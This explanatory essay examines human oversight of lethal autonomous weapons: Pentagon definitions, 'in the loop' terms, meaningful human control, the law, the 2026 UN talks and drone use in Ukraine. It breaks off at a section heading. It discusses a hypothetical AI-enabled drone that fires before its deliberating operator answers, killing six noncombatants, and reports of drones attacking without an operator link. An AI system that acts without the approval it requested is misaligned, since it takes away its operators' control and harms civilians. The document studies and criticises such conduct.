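# Human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons at the operator level

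## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does its operator do?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. The operator, often a junior soldier, launches, directs, watches or stops the weapon. A commander above the operator authorises its use and sets the limits of the mission. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define such weapons and how much control people must keep over them, much of that time at the United Nations in Geneva.

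Autonomous weapons are, in a sense, older than artificial intelligence. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde remarked in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that a landmine is autonomous in a sense, because it explodes when someone steps on it. Small drones with AI on board are newer, and they can attack a target that nobody set beforehand. Small armed drones are also cheap enough to issue to infantry, so the operator may rank well below anyone who used to choose targets.

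### Three categories and three loops

Most discussions start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which depend on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still track and identify objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the weapon onto its target in the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, which means they are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A supervised weapon is still autonomous under the department's definition because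 it can select its own targets.

Academics more often talk about a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody can override. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by the early 1990s, arguably belongs in this last group.

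These categories only roughly match the terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop." The department counts a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target, even if nobody can call the missile back. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target but out of it once the missile is in flight.

The directive is harder to apply to groups of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, the directive does not make clear whether an operator has selected those targets, and the swarm may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous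 without any human action.

The core definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version drops the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. A bigger revision may be coming. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

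### One weapon, several modes

The same weapon can fit different labels, depending on how people choose to operate it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with the operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly a whole mission alone while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive described a procedure in which the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. That procedure puts a human in the loop, but people could choose to run the drone differently.

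Phalanx is a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. Sailors can watch it and switch it off, which would seem to put them on the loop. But *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classifies Phalanx as an out-of-the-loop system because humans are far less able than the machine to monitor and react. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much time the sailor has. A sailor with a minute to spare is on the loop, but is for practical purposes out of it when a missile is a few seconds away.

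An operator who approves strikes by radio is in the loop only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the software determines whether the weapon stops its attack or continues without the operator. STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2s in Libya that went after convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

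The Department of Defense anticipates that a weapon may switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A weapon with both modes generally needs the same senior approval as a purely autonomous one, with exceptions such as supervised defences against missile attack. Regional commanders must then use each weapon in line with its approval.

Some officers would rather drop the loop terms. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that a human is always in the loop because people design autonomous weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux cites the Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". They are right that a good deal of human judgement comes before launch, but a loop that wide also includes landmines, and the phrase no longer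 describes what the operator can do. Using the term this broadly also causes confusion about policy. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". In the directive, the department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. The loop terms are worth keeping if "the loop" means a single attack.

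### The targeting cycle

When a target turns up during an operation, US forces and their allies follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American doctrine calls this dynamic targeting, and the Department of Defense (2018) describes the steps in its manual on joint targeting. They take place during the execution stage of a slower planning cycle. A Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide divides that cycle into six phases, with the commander's decision coming before mission planning and execution.

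| Step | What happens | Who normally acts |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone detects a possible target | Observer, or the crew of a reconnaissance drone |
| Fix | Someone pins down its position and works out what it is | Observer |
| Track | Someone keeps it in view | Observer |
| Target | Someone checks it against the law and the orders in force, picks a weapon and decides whether to attack | Commander, or an observer with delegated authority; a legal adviser may advise |
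| Engage | Someone fires or flies the weapon | Operator |
| Assess | Someone judges the result and whether to strike again | Observer reports, commander decides |

Armies deliberately separate the observer from the person who fires. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional writing, describes how this works with mortars. A forward observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and calls for fire. The mortar crew receives the firing data and shoots, but does not choose the target. A trained person therefore decides whether to use the weapon, and investigators can later identify that person. Legal advisers normally work beside a senior commander, far from the mortar. Commanders rely heavily on these advisers to learn what they may authorise, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on authorities, but the advisers do not give the order.

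An FPV drone is a small drone, often carrying explosives, that a pilot flies through its own camera. One pilot can spot, choose and hit a target in seconds, as The Cove warns. Some teams still divide the work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, counts three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian FPV strike, including a commander who decides whether to attack. But the equipment works just as well without the commander.

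After launch, an autonomous weapon's software can carry out every step from "find" to "engage". The human decisions that used to fall under "target" must then come before launch, when the commander and the operator know less about what the weapon will encounter.

### After launch: guide, observe, terminate

Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, its operator has up to three tasks: guiding, observing and terminating. Guiding means giving the weapon new information or instructions, such as a smaller search area, a changed mission or a software update. The operator must stay within the commander's intent and may not invent a new mission. Observing means monitoring the weapon's reports on its own status and, where the sensors allow, what is happening around the target. Terminating means calling off an attack or shutting the weapon down.

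The Department of Defense has design rules that correspond to these tasks. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or obtain further input from the operator.

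Observing matters most of the three, because an operator who cannot see what is going wrong has no reason to guide or stop the weapon. It is also the hardest to keep up, because the weapon may act faster than a person can follow and a long watch with nothing to do dulls attention. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some weapons, such as fire-and-forget weapons with no data link, leave the operator none of these tasks after launch.

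### Permission to attack

The Cove distinguishes training, qualification and authority, which soldiers often confuse. Training is learning a skill. Qualification is formal certification that the skill meets a set standard. Authority is the power, delegated by a commander, to decide that a particular target may be attacked, and is usually called targeting authority. A soldier may be trained to fly an FPV drone but have no qualification in targeting, or may have that qualification but lack targeting authority for the vehicle on the screen.

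Institutions tend to work on training and qualification first. The US Department of Defense requires the armed services to certify that operators know a weapon's capabilities and the doctrine for its use. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the project building the command had set 4 December 2026 as its date for directing the services on robotics career fields. A career field can give an army qualified operators, but someone must still decide which of them may approve a strike.

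An operator's authority is limited by rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law. For instance, a commander might forbid attacks on any vehicle inside a town without a second confirmation, even if the law would allow some of those attacks.

Under the rules of engagement lies international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, which no commander can waive. Three of its duties come up constantly with autonomous weapons:

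- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
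- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Precaution applies most directly to the operator after launch. A duty to suspend an attack has little practical effect unless someone can see that the situation has changed and can stop the weapon.

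### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions but does not attack. Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the best-known example. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military uses it in every combatant command, the large headquarters that each oversee a region or function. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy applies only to weapons, so on an ordinary reading it does not cover Maven.

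Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in their CSIS paper that this line is in the wrong place. Software that picks targets and assigns drones to them could do what the definition describes, they say, and if it did so without an operator it should count as an autonomous weapon, even though it only runs on a server. The question may soon become a practical one. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a technology firm's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes an American targeting doctrine in which commanders would monitor strikes that AI initiates. The doctrine's text is still secret, so that account deserves some caution.

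The distinction holds for now, and it matters for judging evidence because much of the evidence on how people check a machine's choice of target comes from decision-support systems. That evidence carries over to autonomous weapons because the mental task is much the same. A person sees a machine's choice and must judge, with limited time and partial information, whether it is wrong. An operator who approves each strike by a semi-autonomous drone is doing nearly the same job as an analyst who approves targets from a list.

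The comparison with an analyst applies less well to an operator on the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, whereas a proposed strike doesn't launch until the analyst approves it. The analyst also often has more time, and colleagues to ask. If people approve bad targets with little scrutiny even when a strike needs their approval, it would be surprising if they caught more with only seconds to intervene.

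## What counts as meaningful control by an operator, and do any rules require it?

An operator who approves a whole list of targets without looking at them is in the loop but doesn't control the attacks. Critics of autonomous weapons wanted a standard that would rule this out, and most of them settled on meaningful human control, which requires people to have real, informed influence over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy, and diplomats soon began using it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* attributes some of this success to the phrase's "constructive ambiguity". Governments could endorse it without agreeing on its meaning, which they still dispute.

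### What the main accounts ask of an operator

Article 36 holds that meaningful control requires information, action and accountability. The operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Afterwards, the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The requirement of positive action is the strictest. Taken literally, it excludes any weapon that attacks unless someone stops it, even if the operator is watching closely.

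Roff and Moyes argued in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats, that someone who presses a fire button because a computer has signalled, without understanding the situation, isn't really exercising control. They wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user to know what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will enter. The user must also act while that knowledge is still current, which is difficult if the weapon then flies around for hours.

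Roff and Moyes also wanted a means of timely intervention, and people who must answer for the result. They allowed that the intervention might have to come from another system or process when a weapon works faster than people can, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. So an operator might have no usable stop button and still satisfy this part of their account, provided that something else can stop the weapon.

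*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses a thought experiment to make a similar complaint about empty actions. A person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about any of the shots. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether to shoot.

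From cases like this, Horowitz and Scharre drew three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

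No single person needs to know everything. A pilot may rely on a colleague who chose the target, as long as each is accountable for their own part.

Horowitz and Scharre deliberately left the ability to call off an attack out of their account of meaningful control. In 2014 a group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had demanded it, along with "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. They argued that a standard armies have rarely or never met can't show what is new about autonomous weapons. They are right about the history, but a rock lands within seconds, roughly where someone aimed it, and the ability to call off an attack matters more the longer a weapon searches. The newer version of Israel's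 Harpy can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven put less emphasis on the operator and proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Surrender is a reason to hold fire, so a weapon that can't recognise a surrendering soldier fails this condition if nobody is in a position to stop it. Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and grasps their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person might be an engineer or a commander, so in principle a system could meet both conditions even if its operator wasn't paying attention.

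Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, started from the reasons for wanting control at all. They derived three roles that a human must always keep:

- The "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Researchers have shown that image-recognition software can mistake a school bus for an ostrich or a turtle for a rifle, errors that a person would spot at once.
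- The "accountability attractor" is someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- The "moral agency enactor" makes the decision to take a life, so that no machine makes it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one level of control suits every weapon. By default, they want a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming shells and missiles are the obvious candidates, since they don't select people as targets. For faster offensive weapons, they expect on-the-loop supervision to become a formality.

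### A drone that fires while its operator is deciding

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes a scenario that is useful for comparing these accounts. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, alerts its operators and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

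Trabucco doesn't explain why the drone fired without an answer. It may have malfunctioned. But she also mentions a campaign planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and the vehicle was still in one, so perhaps the drone did what its designers and the planner had set it up to do.

Under Article 36's account, clearly nobody had meaningful control of the strike, because no operator took a positive action. Roff and Moyes would agree. They also require a human to order each attack, and the planner gave only general permission, not an order to attack this vehicle.

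The answer is less certain on Horowitz and Scharre's account. They accept that sailors control a ship's automatic missile defences without approving each shot, because people decide when to activate the system, know the rules it follows and can switch it off. If the Reaper's operator had knowingly switched on a drone that attacks by itself in remote areas, that might count as an informed decision too. But this drone asked for permission, and most operators would assume that it would wait for an answer before firing. An operator with a false belief about what the weapon will do next isn't making an informed decision. A message reading "firing in fifteen seconds unless cancelled" would remove that objection, although the operator would have no more time and know no more about the people in the vehicle. Such a small change in wording shouldn't make so much difference, which suggests that the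 account needs a firmer position on how much time an operator must have.

Doubt about who was in the vehicle was a reason to wait, but the drone responded to the closing window instead, so it failed to track the reasons that mattered. The tracing condition might still be met if whoever set the drone to fire by default understood what that setting could do. As for Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles, the operator was there as a fail-safe but ran out of time, and no person decided that these six people should die. It is harder to say whether anyone could be convicted, a question that belongs to the wider problem of responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

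Most of the trouble comes from the drone's default, which was to treat a delay as permission to strike. The operator was thinking before killing, which is what every account of meaningful control calls for. If the drone had needed approval to strike, the operator would have kept a veto while hesitating. Requiring approval would at least mean that a human had decided, though it would not guarantee good judgement, since a person with fifteen seconds may approve a strike as blindly as the person watching the light bulb.

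### Can control be spread over many people?

Trabucco thinks that asking whether the operator had meaningful control is the wrong question, because other people had already shaped the strike by the time the alert appeared. She divides a weapon's life into three stages: design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement.

By the time operators take over an autonomous weapon, they have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, Trabucco argues in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Designers have already chosen the training data, the software's limits and what the operator sees. Operators may respond differently to a screen that reports a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to one that reports a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't, though the information is the same. Planners have also decided whether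 to use the weapon in a given place. A desert or most of the open sea poses fewer risks to civilians than a city. Trabucco still regards operators as essential, because only they can watch the weapon in action and end an engagement.

She is therefore unimpressed by Article 36's requirements. She points out that the law already obliges attackers to gather information about a target, so demanding it adds nothing. She also argues that requiring a positive action for each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability can't affect how the weapon behaves because it comes after the attack. Her argument about accountability is the weakest of the three. Roff and Moyes had already observed that people act differently when they know they will face consequences, so a planner who expects to answer for a drone's mistakes has a reason to restrict where it may fire.

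Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, similarly argued in 2019 that many people already share control of a strike in conventional air operations, and that the pilot may have rather little of it. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot attacking a fixed target that others selected in advance. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders approve the target before take-off, and sensors and computers find it and guide the bomb. It would be strange to require the operator of an autonomous weapon to understand the attack more fully than a bomber pilot does.

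The comparison is limited, because the people who planned the pilot's mission considered a particular target. If an autonomous weapon finds its own target after launch, everyone in the chain may have done their part without any of them considering what it hits. Roff and Moyes therefore insist on human control at the tactical level, over individual attacks. Under their standard, a general's order for a campaign doesn't count as control over an attack within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order.

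Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same objection to the Dutch government's argument that commanders exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" when they plan an operation. Planning can work for targets that are known and can be mapped in advance, but it helps much less with targets that appear during the mission. It also leaves the weapon unrestrained once it is in the air, even though a street that was empty at launch may be full of people an hour later.

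Unlike the Dutch, Trabucco doesn't claim that human involvement across the stages of a weapon's life adds up to meaningful control. She also doubts that supervision alone would be enough, so it is unclear what would be. In her example, humans are involved at every stage, yet six people die in a strike that no one decided on.

Roff and Moyes agree with the defenders of a wider loop that control should begin in the design office and continue through investigations after an attack. They disagree about whether good decisions made earlier can make up for the absence of a human judgement about the attack itself. They plausibly can for a missile-defence gun, because almost anything flying at a warship at a missile's speed is a legitimate target, but they can't when the target is a vehicle that may contain six civilians. Trabucco is right that a better designer or planner could have prevented the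 deaths, but the operator should still have had the final decision on the attack.

### Does the law already require human control?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group Article 36 takes its name, obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Trabucco sees this review as the main legal test. She argues that international humanitarian law doesn't explicitly require human control, but does require that any weapon comply with the existing rules. If a weapon passes its legal review, she sees little reason to think that the law also demands meaningful control.

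Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought on meaningful human control. One treats it as a design principle that helps armies obey existing law. The other considers it a separate legal requirement, so a weapon without it would be illegal even if it always distinguished soldiers from civilians and never caused excessive harm. Some in the second school say this requirement always existed, but nobody needed to write it down because until now there was no way to use force without direct human control.

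The best textual support comes from Article 57 of the same protocol. It places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that humans must exercise judgement attack by attack. The inference is partly reasonable, since the law places duties on people. But Article 57 doesn't specify how long before the strike the person must decide. A commander who studies a stretch of desert, marks it on a map and releases a weapon there for an hour has arguably planned an attack and taken precautions.

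Much therefore depends on how large a single attack can be, which Roff and Moyes concede the law leaves partly open. An attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has set limits on how far apart they can be or how long the attack can last. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as an attack. If a week-long search across a province counts as one attack, a single decision at the start would satisfy the duty, and the requirement of human judgement would mean very little.

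People who care mainly about lawful results also have a serious argument against requiring human control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel neither fear nor anger and can risk holding fire for longer. He admitted that "daunting problems" stood in the way. But if engineers solved them and removing the human meant fewer dead civilians, insisting on human control would look like a harmful formality.

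Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a weapon can be better on average and still make terrible mistakes in particular cases. Machines and people tend to err in different ways, so a person could catch errors that the machine would miss, and removing that person may breach the duty to take all feasible precautions. This reply is strong, but it depends on the large assumption that a person in the operator's position actually catches the errors. If people mostly approve them, the legal argument for keeping a person there is much weaker.

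The philosopher Susanne Burri offers a way to avoid the dilemma. A conscientious commander, she says, will use an autonomous weapon only where they can tell in advance that its attacks would be permissible. Johannes Himmelreich gives a more exact account of the control this involves. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
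- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in all relevantly similar situations.

The outcome can be a matter of probability, so a commander may accept some risk and still be in control. The phrase "relevantly similar" matters because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield matches the one they have in mind. That confidence may be justified over open water, but not if enemy troops can move a radar next to a school while a Harpy circles overhead.

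Someone who wants only lawful results must still predict those results, and a commander can do that only with good information, a reliable weapon and a limited mission. These conditions are most of what advocates of meaningful control wanted, which leaves a much narrower dispute over whether a person must judge each particular strike. Existing law seems to require human judgement about each attack, but its text does not require a person to approve every strike.

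### What American, British and Red Cross policy asks for

The American standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon chose the word "judgment" rather than "control", and a commander can exercise judgment long before the weapon fires. The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version.

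The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It mainly makes some weapons harder to get approved. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from this review only if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and shoot at objects, not people. A drone that hunts soldiers would need the senior approvals even if an operator watched it throughout.

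Trabucco's drone would not break the directive simply by firing without approval, but requesting permission and then firing without it would probably violate the department's rule on clear controls. The department's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These protections are useful, but a drone that displayed an accurate countdown could satisfy them and still give its operator only seconds to act.

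Congress may make the standard more specific. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and give operators a way to intervene or end an engagement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft also calls for fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would give operators firmer guarantees than the directive does, but it would not require approval for each strike. The House committee's version is vaguer and defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's chances uncertain. The Pentagon is also rewriting the directive but has not published the new version.

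British policy has moved closer to the American position. The Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for weapons capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that no existing or foreseeable weapon has this capability, so the definition let the ministry postpone the problem of human control. A House of Lords committee called the definition "out of step" with usage elsewhere. In 2022 the ministry adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be live supervision, which could give the operator a stop button, or limits that people set in advance, which could leave the operator with no role after launch.

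The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much tighter limits. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. An operator would then have less to supervise and be better able to intervene. These rules would prohibit Trabucco's drone if its target was the people in the vehicle. The Red Cross can't make law, so it has to persuade governments to adopt its proposals.

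### The UN talks and their outcome in 2026

Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the agreement went no further. The principle doesn't specify which human is responsible or what that person must be able to do.

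In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text". Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the term the Americans prefer, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later over 70 states supported negotiating on that basis (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

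The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to the AFP story in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A definition settles which weapons a future rule would cover, but it gives operators no new powers and commanders no new duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report understated the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the journalist Magnus Løvold called the report heavily watered down and blamed those two countries.

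The convention's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what came next. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A bloc of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

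The majority made repeated concessions during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft on the screen still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reported that the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

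States' positions largely follow the legal dispute. Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and had argued earlier that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Most participating governments replied that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law.

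In 2022 China proposed a narrower ban, covering only weapons that combine several features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A working stop button would apparently exempt a weapon from this ban, even if its operator had no realistic chance of using it in time.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The Swiss description is generous, since Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol when the experts finish, and an agreed text could contain non-binding commitments. For at least the next two years, how much control an operator has will depend mostly on national policy, the design of the weapon and the orders of the commander who deploys it.

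## How much control do operators have in today's wars?

Most public evidence about operators comes from Ukraine, where both armies use small attack drones in huge numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, up from thousands the year before, according to *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. In most attacks a person still chooses the target. Fully autonomous weapons are not yet widely used, according to an AFP story in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), though analysts say Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran.

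### From live video to no video

The pilot of a manually flown FPV drone wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. The drone can fly about 30 kilometres from the pilot and exceed 100 kilometres an hour, and its battery lasts around an hour. The pilot looks for a target, decides to attack and dives the drone into it. Some small drones instead hover and drop a grenade or a mortar shell. Either way, the pilot can put explosives through the windscreen of a moving car.

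The pilot can call off the attack until the drone hits or drops its munition. A mortar crew can't do that once the shell has left the tube, and usually can't see the target either. But the pilot's view is limited to what The Cove describes as a flat, compressed image, watched at speed and under stress. The Cove also describes the drone's warhead as roughly as powerful as a 60mm mortar round.

This control depends on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. The pilot's screen goes blank, the drone stops responding, and an attack by a simple FPV drone usually fails. Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that jamming routinely cuts the link near the front. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a kill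 zone there that extends about 25 kilometres on each side of the line.

Some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which unreels behind them as they fly and carries video and commands as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect these signals, so the pilot can watch the target and break off the attack until the moment of impact. However, the drone has to trail kilometres of cable, which can snag or snap.

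The other way is terminal guidance, which reduces the need for a link. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen and locks on. The software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Some fibre-optic drones also have lock-on, so they continue their attack if the cable breaks. These drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because the pilot has still chosen the target.

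With terminal guidance, the pilot's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds. The pilot may be able to cancel the attack in that time if the link survives. If jamming has cut it, the pilot can't see or react to a child stepping out from behind the vehicle. Many artillery shells spend longer than eleven seconds in the air, so armies have long accepted this kind of risk. But terminal guidance also means the pilot has to identify the target from further away than when flying the drone manually to impact, so the target fills less of the screen.

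If a drone selects its own target, the operator's work may be over before take-off. The operator sets a course or an area and the kinds of object to attack. The drone flies there, searches with its camera and attacks something that matches what its software was trained to recognise. Without a communications link, the operator cannot see what the drone is doing or stop the attack.

Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But The Cove reports that Ukraine's digital ministry confirmed in May 2025 that forces had used AI-guided FPV drones that launch from larger carrier drones and identify, select and attack their own targets. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though officials may count a person's choice of area as human involvement.

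Carey concludes that the requirement for a person to approve every attack is "effectively dead". That requirement depends on a working link to the weapon, enough time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war has undermined all three. Operators report that attacks come faster than they can properly review them. Even politicians who defend the requirement want exceptions. Carey quotes Britain's armed forces minister as saying both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required".

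Carey is right about drones that lose their link, but he goes too far in declaring the requirement dead. Fibre-optic cable can keep the link open under heavy jamming. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, armies had until recently used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that operators had already chosen. Operators can therefore still choose the target in many attacks, although they often can't veto the strike in the last few seconds.

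### One soldier, two jobs

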